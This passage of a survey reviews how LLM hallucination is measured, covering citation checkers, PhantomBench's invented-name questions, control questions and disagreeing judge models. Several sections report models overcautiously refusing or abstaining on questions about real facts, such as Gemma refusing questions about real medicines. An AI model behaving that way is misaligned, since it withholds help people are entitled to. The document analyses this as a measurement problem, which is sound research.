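Faulty images are another source of false flags. GPT-4o-mini checked whether each image lacked its target and passed only 717 of the 800. Some digital clocks, for example, showed part of a time. The published rates still use all 800 images. The 83 doubtful ones account for about 10% of the answers, so in the worst case they could add about 10 percentage points of false flags to a model's rate. The paper also reports its rates inconsistently, giving InternVL2.5-8B an average of 14.40% in a table and 3.42% in the text.

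In *Tone Matters*, an earlier study by much of the same team, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had people decide which answers were hallucinations, because they considered fixed keyword rules too unreliable for answers whose meaning depends on context. A person can easily tell "the badge reads Security" from "the guard's name is Security". But the earlier study produced 9,000 answers from three models, while the later one produced 36,000 from nine, which makes a rule much more attractive. The two studies used different sets of images and mostly different models, so the team would have to score the same answers both ways to find out how much accuracy they lost by using a rule.

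### Invented references that resemble real ones

Checks for invented citations can also make mistakes, though they seem easier because a cited work either exists or doesn't. A checker usually extracts the title from a reference and searches a database for it. The search can miss a real work if the title is garbled or the database doesn't cover it, and an invented title can pass if it is close enough to a real one.

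*Citing Less Critically* (2026) shows how much garbled titles can matter. The researchers removed citations from papers on language technology and asked models to fill the gaps. A database search found 70.5% of the works that GPT-5.1 suggested and 39.5% of those from Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each model, Claude Opus 4.8 then used web search to check 100 of the titles that the database search hadn't found.

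| What the missing title was | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| A real work that the database search had missed | 21% | 3% |
| A real work with a garbled title | 51% | 24% |
| An invented work | 28% | 73% |

If we counted every missing title as invented, the rates would be 29.5% for GPT-5.1 and 60.5% for Haiku, about twice as high. Applying the shares in the table lowers the rates to about 8% and 44%, which makes Haiku's more than five times as high. The researchers also count garbled titles as hallucinations, which gives about 23% and 59%.

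*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, uses a stricter definition. It counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches find no such publication and the reference contains demonstrably false details, not just a missing venue or author.

Close imitations cause the opposite error. In one example from *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model listed five works that supposedly cited a study of nerve damage in long COVID. None had a valid DOI (a publication's permanent identifier), but their titles averaged 0.757 in similarity to the closest real titles, where 1 is identical. A title with that score would pass a checker that accepts 0.7 but fail one that requires 0.9. *GhostCite* (2026) used a threshold of 0.9 and flagged 2,530 of about 2.2 million citations in papers on AI and computer security. A higher threshold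 catches more imitations but also flags more real titles that contain typing or scanning errors.

The number of flags in a paper helps to separate invented references from parsing errors. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) confirmed at least one invented reference in every paper with nine or more flagged references, while papers with only a few flags often contained parsing errors, which rarely occur many times in one reference list. But most of the papers with invented references had only a few, so a threshold of nine would miss them. Checking authors and dates as well as titles doesn't solve the problem either. The tool in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) compared several fields with one database and still missed six references that an expert had identified as fabricated.

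In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five checkers on 104 references they had verified by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 were problematic. The problematic ones included references with wrong details and references to works nobody could find.

| Checker | Problematic references flagged | Sound references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
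| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |

HalRef flagged almost three quarters of the problematic references and the same share of the sound ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart on this set. The references came from only three documents, and HalRef is built for PDFs in one conference's format, so it may do better elsewhere.

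### Measuring the chance rate

Any search-based score needs a comparison like the one that exposed HalRef. If each question has its own reference, testers can shuffle the references and score each answer against the reference for a different question. For the author test, they would compare the names a model gave for one paper with another paper's true authors. The two papers should come from the same field and have about the same number of authors, because field and author count both affect how often names coincide. Averaging the scores over many shuffles gives a chance rate, c.

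The earlier correction for a scorer's errors works here too, with c in place of f. If every name that the model really recalled matches, s is 1. When the measured share of matches is m, the share g that the model really recalled is then

g = (m − c)/(1 − c).

Suppose shuffling the author lists gave a chance rate of 1%. Correcting for this would lower the share of matching names for the least-cited papers from 1.9% to 0.9%, removing about half of the apparent recall. For the most-cited papers, the share would fall only from 76.1% to 75.9%.

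In a multiple-choice test, the chance rate is known in advance. Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose the right author list from four options and applied the same formula with c = 0.25. For papers with at most two citations, the corrected accuracy was 0.79, although the model could name almost none of their authors unaided. It fell to 0.53 when each wrong option differed from the correct list by one name, usually a real collaborator of the first author. The model could often recognise authors it had failed to name, so an invented list does not prove that the model lacked the information. This matters when deciding whether to call the error a confabulation.

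Shuffling changes nothing when testers check every answer against the same keyword list, so they need control questions. Suppose they want to know whether asking about legal trouble leads a model to make up lawsuits. They choose companies that have never been in court and search the answers for "court" and "settlement". The control questions cover the history of similar companies without mentioning the law. Some of those answers will contain the keywords anyway, for example because a founder played on a tennis court or the company began in a frontier settlement.

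The keywords appear in 16 of 200 probed answers (8%) and 12 of 200 control answers (6%). The excess is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.08 × 0.92/200 + 0.06 × 0.94/200) ≈ 0.0255,

or 2.55 points. The 95% interval is 2 ± 1.96 × 2.55, or about −3 to +7 points. It includes zero, so the search has not shown any confabulation. Without the controls, the testers might have reported a hallucination rate of 8%.

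The result also doesn't rule out confabulation, since the data are compatible with an excess of up to 7 points. The testers would need about 2,500 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true excess of 2 points. Repeating the same few questions to reach that number would make the interval too narrow, because answers to the same question resemble one another.

Subtraction also assumes that chance matches are equally likely in both groups. Suppose the model answered 100 of the 200 probes with a bare "I don't know". Those answers can't contain a keyword, so we'd expect about 6 chance matches among the probed answers instead of 12. The excess would then be 10 answers, or 5 percentage points. Subtraction also doesn't account for inventions that the search missed. To include those, we have to correct for the scorer's error rates, as we would with a judge model.

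Older data can also serve as the control. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Their first search left 4.9% unmatched. Removing references to non-academic sources reduced this to 2.33%, and extracting the titles more accurately reduced it to 1.54%, before a final search of Google Scholar. Because some real references had always failed such searches, they counted only the rise above the level from before chatbots came into wide use. By August 2025, the rise was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, also preprint servers, and 0.27% in the journal archive PubMed Central.

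This method estimates the total number of invented references without identifying which ones are invented. It would overestimate the total if authors had also begun citing more real works that the databases don't cover. It could underestimate the total because the Google Scholar step accepts a title that several papers cite, even if nobody can find the work itself. An invented reference can pass this step once enough authors have copied it, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that exist only as citations.

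The number of fabricated references found depends heavily on the search method. Badalova and Mayr describe an audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, which found 4,046 in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* audit checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, so it could not detect fabricated references that had neither. Both teams studied the same archive, so most of the gap probably comes from how they counted.

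### Reading every flagged answer

In the lawsuit example, the subtraction could not establish whether the model confabulated, but someone might be able to tell by reading the 16 flagged answers, which would take a few minutes. If five of them describe court cases that never happened, the model confabulated in at least 2.5% of the probed answers, even though the interval for the excess included zero.

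Reading the flagged answers also catches false flags that the controls can't remove. An honest reply such as "I know of no court case involving this company" contains a keyword, but the model will rarely write it unless the question mentions legal trouble. Such replies add to the probed count but not the control count, so they are still counted as confabulation after subtraction. The reader should see flagged answers from both groups mixed together and, as far as possible, not know which question produced each one, since knowing may make the reader more suspicious of the probed answers.

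The 184 unflagged answers may still contain misses, such as an invented lawsuit that the model describes as a "legal dispute". Reading a random sample of them gives an upper limit on the share of misses. If all 50 answers in a sample are sound, that share could still be about 6%, or 11 of the 184.

Testers can also use the false flags to improve the search, as Jiang and colleagues did. They should then try the new rule on answers they have not yet read, because a whitelist built from a set of false flags will remove those flags even if it fails on other answers.

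## Questions about things that do not exist

A search for names can go wrong because an invented name may match a real one by chance. Testers can avoid most of this problem by asking about something that doesn't exist. If there has never been a "Delta Air train crash", any place or date that a model gives for it must be wrong. The question also helps identify the source of the error, because the model can't have learned facts about an event that never happened. The scorer needs no reference answer and only has to decide whether the model abstained.

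In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked 23 models questions about things that do not exist. Average hallucination rates in their main results range from 1.4% to 86.7%, depending on the model and the kind of question.

### How PhantomBench invents its names

Jung and Gonen began with 17 lists of real things. Five contain terms from medicine, science and law, and the other twelve contain names, mostly of events such as festivals, elections and accidents.

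A program invents terms by first joining pieces of real words, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words in a real term with words from a pool of these blends and ordinary words. This turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", but it also produces terms such as "levamisole dermatitis", in which both words are real.

The program invents a name by joining a common phrase from one of the lists to a less common one from the same list. For example, "Methods in" and "Intelligent Human" become the conference name "Methods in Intelligent Human".

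This produced 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen searched for each one in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, using four capitalization patterns. They discarded the 31,001 candidates with at least one exact match. After thinning out the phrases that occurred too often, they had 36,901 terms and 25,510 names left.

"Non-existent" therefore means that the exact words do not appear in Dolma. Of the discarded candidates, 3,402 had only one match, and many of these would have passed if the collection had been slightly smaller. Some of the names that did pass probably exist too.

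The four main kinds of question ask whether the thing exists, what it means, when it appeared and where it appeared. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labels each answer as an abstention or not. The hallucination rate is the number of answers that are not abstentions divided by the number of questions. On a sample of 120 answers, the judge agreed with four human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

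### Asking whether it exists and asking what it means

The table gives the percentage of answers that did not abstain for a subset of 1,060 invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it appear? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 19.2 |
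| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 6.3% of the terms as real when asked directly, but explained 41.6% of them when asked what they meant. It did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on three of the four kinds of question. Larger models were not reliably better either. The 70B version of Llama 3 explained 50.9% of the terms, almost twice as many as the 8B version.

Six models answered questions about the full set. Their rates, averaged over the four kinds of question, ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. These averages give each of the 17 lists equal weight, although one list supplied 28,347 items and another 300. Weighting every item equally instead raises Llama's rate on questions about meaning from 13.8% to 18.8%.

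Jung and Gonen attribute the difference between the first two columns to presupposition. A question presupposes whatever it takes for granted, as "Where was X discovered?" takes for granted that X exists. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) found independent evidence that presupposition affects answers. They turned each of about 13,000 true and false claims into five requests that assumed the claim more and more strongly, from a neutral question to a demand for an article citing evidence for it. The more strongly a request assumed a claim, the more often models agreed with it, whether or not it was true. Even models that reason step by step before answering failed to challenge between 37% and 70% of the false claims in the strongest requests.

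The two strongest levels also change the task by asking for a piece of writing, not just an answer. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers that supported false claims and found fabricated evidence in about 12% of them, almost all of it at these two levels. The demand for evidence, rather than the presupposition, probably explains part of this.

Presupposition can't be the whole explanation for the PhantomBench results. "When did X first emerge?" presupposes that X exists at least as strongly as "What does X mean?", yet Llama 3.1 8B answered 0.9% of the questions about dates and 26.4% of those about meaning. Jung and Gonen suggest that open questions allow more plausible answers. A simpler possibility is that a model can often work out a term's meaning from its words, but not its date.

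The scoring may also lower the rates for dates and places. A model might reply that a term "isn't something that was released at a certain point", which treats the term as real but gives no date. Jung and Gonen count such a reply as an abstention in a finer classification of the answers.

Another comparison is missing many answers. GPT-OSS 20B is an open reasoning model with a setting for how much it reasons. On questions about where invented terms came from, its rate was 72.7% at the low setting and 43.9% at the medium one. But at the medium setting, the model reached the length limit before answering three quarters of the questions, and Jung and Gonen calculated the rate from the rest. If it had answered them all, its rate could have been anywhere from 11% to 86%, so the apparent benefit of more reasoning may come from which questions it finished answering.

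### Different inventions, different rates

The rate also depends on how testers invent the names. Bang and colleagues used two methods in *HalluLens*. For animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, they swapped words between real names and checked the results against databases. This gave 8,000 names, such as the animal *Penapis lusitanica*. For businesses, events and products, they had language models make up the names. Models could often recognise names they had generated themselves, so two models proposed names and a third combined them. The researchers then searched the web and removed any name that already existed, leaving 1,950.

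All the questions presupposed that the thing existed, for example "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." A judge model decided whether each answer treated it as real. GPT-4o treated 65.9% of the recombined names as real, and 18.7% of the names that models had made up. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were 69.1% and 10.4%. All 13 models had a higher rate on the recombined names, although the paper's discussion reverses the comparison. One likely reason is that no model has learned much about most real species, so an unfamiliar Latin name is weaker evidence of invention than an unfamiliar printer brand.

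Jung and Gonen found a similar but weaker effect within PhantomBench. Models invented details more often for names that looked more plausible, with rank correlations of about 0.2 for several measures of plausibility. They also had two people rate the plausibility of 50 invented terms and ten rare real ones, and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the invented terms are realistic, because there were only ten real terms and the raters agreed barely more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.06). The raters did find the invented names of events and works more generic than real ones.

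### Is any answer an invention?

Jung and Gonen justify their rate by arguing that "providing any information about a non-existent concept is hallucination by definition". This argument is convincing when a model gives the date of a train crash that never happened, but less so when the non-existent concept has a name made of meaningful words.

Levamisole is a drug that can cause skin reactions, and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin. A model that explains "levamisole dermatitis" as skin inflammation caused by levamisole has read the words sensibly, as a doctor might. Its answer is false only if it also implies that doctors use the term. An answer that adds a discoverer or a list of typical symptoms would be a confabulation, but the rate counts both answers the same way.

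The judge applies a looser rule than the definition. It is instructed to check whether the model gives information about the term "as if it exists, without sufficient caveats or uncertainty". The finer classification counts an answer as an abstention if it breaks the term into its parts and offers a guess. "This seems to mean skin inflammation caused by levamisole" should therefore pass, and "This is skin inflammation caused by levamisole" should fail. These answers differ only in confidence, so a model with a more hesitant style will score better even if it makes the same guesses.

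Bang and colleagues report another example of the same problem. A Claude model described the invented plant *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering plant native to Mexico and added that this was all it could say with confidence. Botanists have named real plants *brandegeei* after a collector who worked in Mexico, so the model may have inferred the location from the name. That inference is reasonable, but the model still presented an invented plant as real.

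Some of the names may also refer to real things. Jung and Gonen had Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web for 2,260 of their terms and names, and it flagged 104 (4.6%) as existing. When they removed these and the items for which the check had failed, the rates for eight models changed by an average of 0.34 percentage points and never by more than 1.12, so this problem does not undermine their conclusions for those models.

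The 4.6% could matter more for a better model. A model that knew all 104 things and described them correctly would have a hallucination rate of 4.6% without inventing anything. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was not among the eight models, accepted 6.3% of the invented terms as real, and some of those answers may have been correct. But Gemini 2.5 Flash may have misread some of its search results, so the number of real things could be lower than 104.

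### Answering about something else

A model may also answer about a different thing without telling the user, which Jung and Gonen call silent substitution. Asked about "deathinducing excitation", for example, a model might describe the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins involved in cell death. The description could be accurate and still be wrong as an answer. This is not a confabulation, because the model has not made up any facts, but the user may conclude that the invented term is real. If the model had said "You may be thinking of the death-inducing signaling complex", the judge would have counted the answer as an abstention.

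Substitution can also be harmless. A model that reads "constantflow element" as "constant flow element" has only inserted a missing space.

Jung and Gonen looked for substitutions among the answers in which the model did not abstain. They found 3,656 that never repeated the name in the question, about 5% of all the answers collected for this analysis. In 327 of these, the model used a very similar spelling that does occur in Dolma. Counting all 327 as abstentions would lower the average hallucination rate by only 0.45 points.

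This figure covers only near-identical spellings, such as the missing space. It excludes substitutions like the signaling complex, whose name differs too much from the one in the question. Jung and Gonen could not count those reliably because a search for larger differences also returned many answers where the model had openly corrected the name. Silent substitution could therefore account for more than 0.45 points, but nobody has measured how much more.

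### False claims inside abstentions

The errors so far make the rate too high. It can also be too low, because a model may abstain on the question and then make a false claim about something related. Asked where the fictitious "Delta Air train crash" took place, Mistral 7B replied that this was not a widely known accident. It then made up a collision at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017 involving a Delta shuttle train. Under the PhantomBench rule, the whole answer counts as sound because the model abstained on the crash.

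Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions from different models. In 23 of them, the model made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 contained false information. These 11 are 17.2% of the 64 abstentions, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 28%.

These misses lower the measured hallucination rate most for models that abstain often. Suppose that 17.2% of every model's abstentions contained a false claim. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 92.7% of the questions, so its hallucination rate would rise from 7.3% to about 23%, while Gemma 3 12B's would rise only from 73.3% to about 78%. Gemma's rate would then be a little over three times Llama's, instead of ten times. The assumption may well be wrong, because a model that abstains in one sentence has less room for error than one that goes on to suggest alternatives. To check it, testers would have to read a sample of abstentions from each model.

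### Models that abstain on real things too

A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a hallucination rate of zero on any test that asked only about invented names. Testers also have to ask about real names to find out whether a model can tell the two apart.

Bang and colleagues also tested the same 13 models on 5,000 short questions about facts from Wikipedia. Here are the results for five of the models.

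| Model | Treated an invented thing as real (%) | Declined a question about a real fact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.8 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.8 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 4.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B abstained on about 87% of the invented things and 83% of the real facts, so it hardly distinguished between them. GPT-4o abstained on 58% of the invented things and 4% of the real facts, although the first column alone makes it look far less reliable than Llama 3.1 8B. Claude 3 Haiku abstained slightly more often on real facts than on invented things. Llama 3.3 70B had a higher hallucination rate than the previous version of the same size, but a larger difference between its two abstention rates (39 points, compared with 24).

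These comparisons are rough because the two sets of questions are not matched. The Wikipedia questions ask for precise details, some from obscure pages, and a small model may decline because it doesn't know the answer. Bang and colleagues call this a false refusal because Wikipedia was probably in the training data. But Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 48% of the questions it attempted, so declining many of the others was probably sensible.

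The Gemma models are a clearer example of too much caution. They refused every question about an invented medicine, but they also refuse to give information about real medicines, so these refusals do not show that they can recognise an invented one.

Jung and Gonen used better-matched controls, asking the same kinds of question about common real terms and names, each with at least 500 matches in Dolma. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B had some of the lowest hallucination rates, but they also abstained relatively often on these controls. Often, though, the model recognised the term but replied that the question did not apply to it, which is reasonable rather than overcautious if someone asks where an abstract concept was discovered.

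### Obscure and odd-sounding controls

The controls need to include obscure real names as well as well-known ones, because a model might answer questions about Paris and France but abstain on anything it has rarely seen. It might also judge names by their sound, in which case it would reject a real place with an unusual name.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, used all these controls in a small test of Gemma 2 2B. Before they modified the model, it gave these results:

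| Questions | Example | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented | The capital of Karvistan | 30 | 40% refused |
| Subtly invented | Who signed the Treaty of Valmora | 30 | 13% refused |
| Real and easy | The capital of France | 25 | 100% correct |
| Real and obscure | The capital of Nauru | 20 | 100% correct |
| Real but odd-sounding | The capital of Vanuatu | 10 | 60% correct |

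The model refused none of the 55 questions about real things. It gave some wrong answers about places with odd-sounding names, but it did not reject real places because of their names. It refused obvious inventions more often than subtle ones, which suggests that the sound of a name has some influence, although the two groups of questions also cover different kinds of fact.

The controls have limits. None of the ten odd-sounding names drew a refusal, but with so few names the true refusal rate could still be as high as 26%. A model with only two billion parameters answered all the "obscure" questions correctly, so they were probably not obscure enough. One control also presupposes something false, because Nauru has no official capital.

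Without real questions, a test would give a perfect score to a program that rejected everything, so testers can also mistake general suspicion for progress. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared methods for making models challenge false presuppositions. The methods that did best on questions with false presuppositions tended to do worst on questions with true ones, because the models rejected claims they could not confirm. For example, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96 of 100 false presuppositions about cancer, but accepted only 36 of 116 true ones.

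Such questions made up about 13% of a small sample of ordinary use. When Wang and colleagues weighted the results by that share, simply asking the question did better than any of the special methods. They list PhantomBench among the tests that contain too many such questions, although Gonen is an author of both papers.

### Claiming to know invented bacteria

In the tests above, models had to answer in their own words. Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, instead asked 57 models to rate how much they knew about 200 invented bacteria. The names were of four kinds, with 50 of each: two English words, two Latin words, a real genus with an invented species (such as *Escherichia phantasmus*), and an invented genus with a real species name (such as *Pseudobacterium coli*).

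A model had to rate its knowledge as limited, intermediate or extensive. Two versions of the question also allowed "NA", for no information, but another version did not. If only "intermediate" and "extensive" count as hallucinations, the rates are between 0% and 0.5% for the leading models and about 65% for the weakest. If "limited" counts as a partial hallucination, the same answers give rates from roughly 0.5% to 92%.

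A model that answers "limited" every time would have a hallucination rate of 0% under the narrow count and 100% under the broad one. Münch and colleagues also use a score that gives 3 points for "NA" or a refusal, 2 for "limited", 1 for "intermediate" and 0 for "extensive". This model would average 2 points out of 3, the same as a model that answered "NA" to two thirds of the questions and claimed extensive knowledge of the rest, though the second model would be much more dangerous for a biologist.

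It isn't obvious that "limited" should count against a model. Münch and colleagues define it as knowing "only basic facts or context", and a model that knows about the real genus *Escherichia* has some context for *Escherichia phantasmus*. In the version without "NA", "limited" is also the label that claims the least knowledge, so a model has to claim some knowledge unless it ignores the instructions and refuses to choose a label.

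The models only had to rate their knowledge of the bacteria, not describe them, so the test measures whether they overstate their knowledge rather than whether they invent facts. A model might rate its knowledge as extensive and then, when asked for details, answer that it has none, while another might choose "limited" and then invent a habitat and a genome. To connect the ratings with confabulation, testers would also have to ask for a description.

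Münch and colleagues did control for models that rate their knowledge as limited whatever they are asked. They asked the models to rate their knowledge of thousands of real species and compared the ratings with the number of Google results for each species. A model that always answered "limited" would do well on the invented names, but its ratings would not rise with the amount of information available. Google counts measure that amount only crudely, as the uncited paper with 49.3 million hits showed, but a two-word Latin name is less likely than an everyday phrase to match unrelated pages.

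### Do invented names stand in for rare ones?

Few users ask about invented terms such as "entermolecule chemistry", but Jung and Gonen argue that their test is useful because models respond to invented names much as they do to rare real ones, for which reference answers are hard to find. To check this similarity, they asked the same kinds of question about real terms and names with no more than 15 matches in Dolma.

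They calculated abstention rates for 64 combinations of eight models, four kinds of question, and either terms or names. The rates for invented things had a correlation of 0.777 with the rates for rare things, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, but only 0.306 with the rates for common things.

The models also abstained in similar ways. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions into five types, such as expressing uncertainty, suggesting another name or asking for context. They then compared the shares of each type using the total variation distance,

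TVD = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|,

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of type k in the two groups. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the groups have no type in common. For the median model, the distance between invented and rare things was 0.09, and the distance between invented and common things was 0.43. The labels are somewhat unreliable, since the judge and the human annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42), but so did the annotators among themselves (0.41).

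The correlation shows that combinations that abstain more on invented things also tend to abstain more on rare ones, but the two rates could still be far apart. If every model abstained exactly 30 percentage points less often on rare things, the correlation would still be 1. Part of the correlation must also come from some models being more cautious than others in general, and eight models is a small sample.

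More importantly, the correlation concerns how often models abstain, not how often they make things up. An answer to a question about an invented term is usually a hallucination, but an answer about a rare real term may be correct. Two models that abstain equally often on rare terms could therefore have very different hallucination rates, and Jung and Gonen's comparison would not distinguish them.

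*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) did measure invention. It used the same question templates to ask models about fabricated artworks and research papers and about real but little-known ones. The real artworks were by lesser-known artists at local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. Models abstained more often on the fabricated items and hallucinated more often on the real ones. Hallucination rates on the fabricated items would therefore have underestimated how often these models made things up about obscure real ones.

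Fan and colleagues suggest that a little-known work leaves some traces in the training data, enough for the model to recognise the name but not enough for it to answer, and that a guess has some chance of being right. A fabricated work leaves no consistent trace.

The two studies may be compatible. Many models have probably learned almost nothing about Jung and Gonen's rare things, which appear at most 15 times in 3.4 billion documents. A paper with a few dozen citations probably appears more often. Models could therefore treat the rarest things like invented ones and make their worst guesses about slightly better-known things. Nobody has tested this by asking the same models about names across the whole range of frequencies and checking the answers.

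Web search weakens the resemblance further. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with search often abstain when asked about invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. A search for a rare real name may well find something, and the model can still misread it or fill in what is missing. A low hallucination rate on invented names may therefore mostly show that these chatbots abstain when a search finds nothing.

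## Judge models that disagree about the same answers

Many of the rates in the last section came from judge models. In human checks, GPT-4o-mini agreed well with people about short answers, and the PhantomBench judge agreed with annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. But a different judge might have given a different rate. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five judge models grade the same answers. On one set of 200 answers, the hallucination rate ranged from 4.5% to 39% depending on the judge.

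The answers came from an AI coach that gives dental hygiene students feedback on how they would handle a patient. DeShong and colleagues built two versions of the coach by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, on 3,800 scenarios and replies that Claude Sonnet 5 had written. Each version answered the same 200 new scenarios.

All the judges had the same instructions, which were to flag an answer if it presented an invented or unsupported claim as fact, such as a symptom or medication that the scenario never mentioned. General clinical knowledge and reasonable recommendations did not count. The score therefore mostly measures unsupported statements about the patient, although it also covers made-up terms and procedures.

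A "lone flag" in the table is a flag on an answer that no other judge flagged, and a "confirmed" flag is one that at least one other judge shared.

| Judge | Qwen coach, flagged (%) | Granite coach, flagged (%) | Lone flags | Flags confirmed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39.0 | 21.5 | 39 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.0 | 17.0 | 15 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.0 | 15.5 | 8 | 88 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2 | 96 |
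| Granite-4.2-30B | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 81 |

The rates range from 3.5% to 39% overall, but the lowest and highest come from different coaches. On the same answers, the highest rate was about nine times the lowest for the Qwen coach and six times the lowest for the Granite coach.

The choice of judge also affects how large the difference between the two coaches appears. All five judges flagged the Qwen coach more often than the Granite coach, but for four of them the difference was only 1 to 3.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. For GPT-6.1 Sol it was 17.5 points, with a 95% interval of 9 to 26.5. Anyone using only that judge would conclude that the Granite coach was clearly more reliable.

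No dental hygiene expert has graded the answers, so we don't know whether GPT-6.1 Sol's 39 lone flags are mistakes or hallucinations that the other four judges missed. If all 39 were mistakes, its rates would fall to 24.5% and 16.5%, much closer to those of Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Two more results suggest that the Granite judge missed hallucinations. It passed 79 of the 400 answers that at least two other judges had flagged. It also passed 33 of 35 answers in which a Qwen coach had run on to the length limit, nearly always with repeated, unrelated or fabricated text. Most of these 35 answers came from a version of the coach trained on fewer scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 18 of them. Granite's two flags seem very low, even though repetition isn't a hallucination and a perfect judge might not flag all 35.

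### Why agreement is not accuracy

Disagreement between judges sets a minimum on their errors. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 78 of the Qwen coach's 200 answers and the Granite judge flagged 9, so they labelled at least 69 answers differently. If every answer either contains a hallucination or does not, one judge was wrong about each of those 69, so at least one judge was wrong about 35 or more. Agreement does not set a maximum on errors, because two judges can make the same mistake.

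The share of a judge's flags that another judge confirms is also a poor measure of accuracy. Some confirmations are chance matches. The published figures imply that the four judges other than Gemma together flagged at least 152 of the 400 answers, so even if Gemma had flagged answers at random, another judge would have confirmed about 38% of its flags or more. The share also doesn't reflect misses, so a judge that flags only the most blatant inventions will have nearly all its flags confirmed, however many subtler ones it passes.

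Judge models share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judge models with human ratings on about 5,000 judgements of essays, chatbot replies and other texts. Three of the judges were ordinary language models. Two others, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer. On all seven sets of texts rated on a scale, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. When Jev was wrong but highly confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

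Rao and Callison-Burch note that the judges could have agreed with one another so much because the human ratings were noisy or because the judges marked more strictly than people do. Most of their tests also concerned text quality, not hallucination. But the result is a good reason not to treat several judges' votes as independent evidence.

*MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, relies on that independence. Its hallucination score starts with Lynx, a model built to detect hallucinations. Only 36% to 57% of Lynx's flags were correct, because it also flagged refusals and incomplete answers. GPT-5 then rechecked every flagged answer and kept only the flags for contradictions and unsupported additions. This removes many false flags but can't catch hallucinations that Lynx missed, because GPT-5 doesn't check the answers that Lynx passed. The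 researchers argue that the two models have no shared blind spot because they come from different families, but the judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested came from different companies and still repeated one another's mistakes.

Shared errors can also distort comparisons between models, because a judge will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones. DeShong and colleagues found no sign that judges favoured coaches from their own model family, but with 200 answers per coach they could have missed a modest effect.

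### Telling sound answers from altered ones

To measure a judge's accuracy, testers need answers they already know are correct or false. *ReFACT* provides 1,001 pairs of a correct answer and an altered, false version. The researchers took popular answers from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated science forum on Reddit, and had a model reverse a statement or replace a term in each. They kept only the alterations that human annotators found plausible but false.

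When models saw one answer at a time, GPT-4o correctly classified 67% of the answers as sound or altered. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, got 71% right, and guessing would get 50%. When models saw the sound and altered versions side by side, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 60% and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 67% to 50%, although the comparison should have made the task easier. This drop was common, but Gemma 3 12B improved from 65% to 71%. GPT-4o's overall score of 0.54 is lower because it averages five tasks, including finding and correcting the error.

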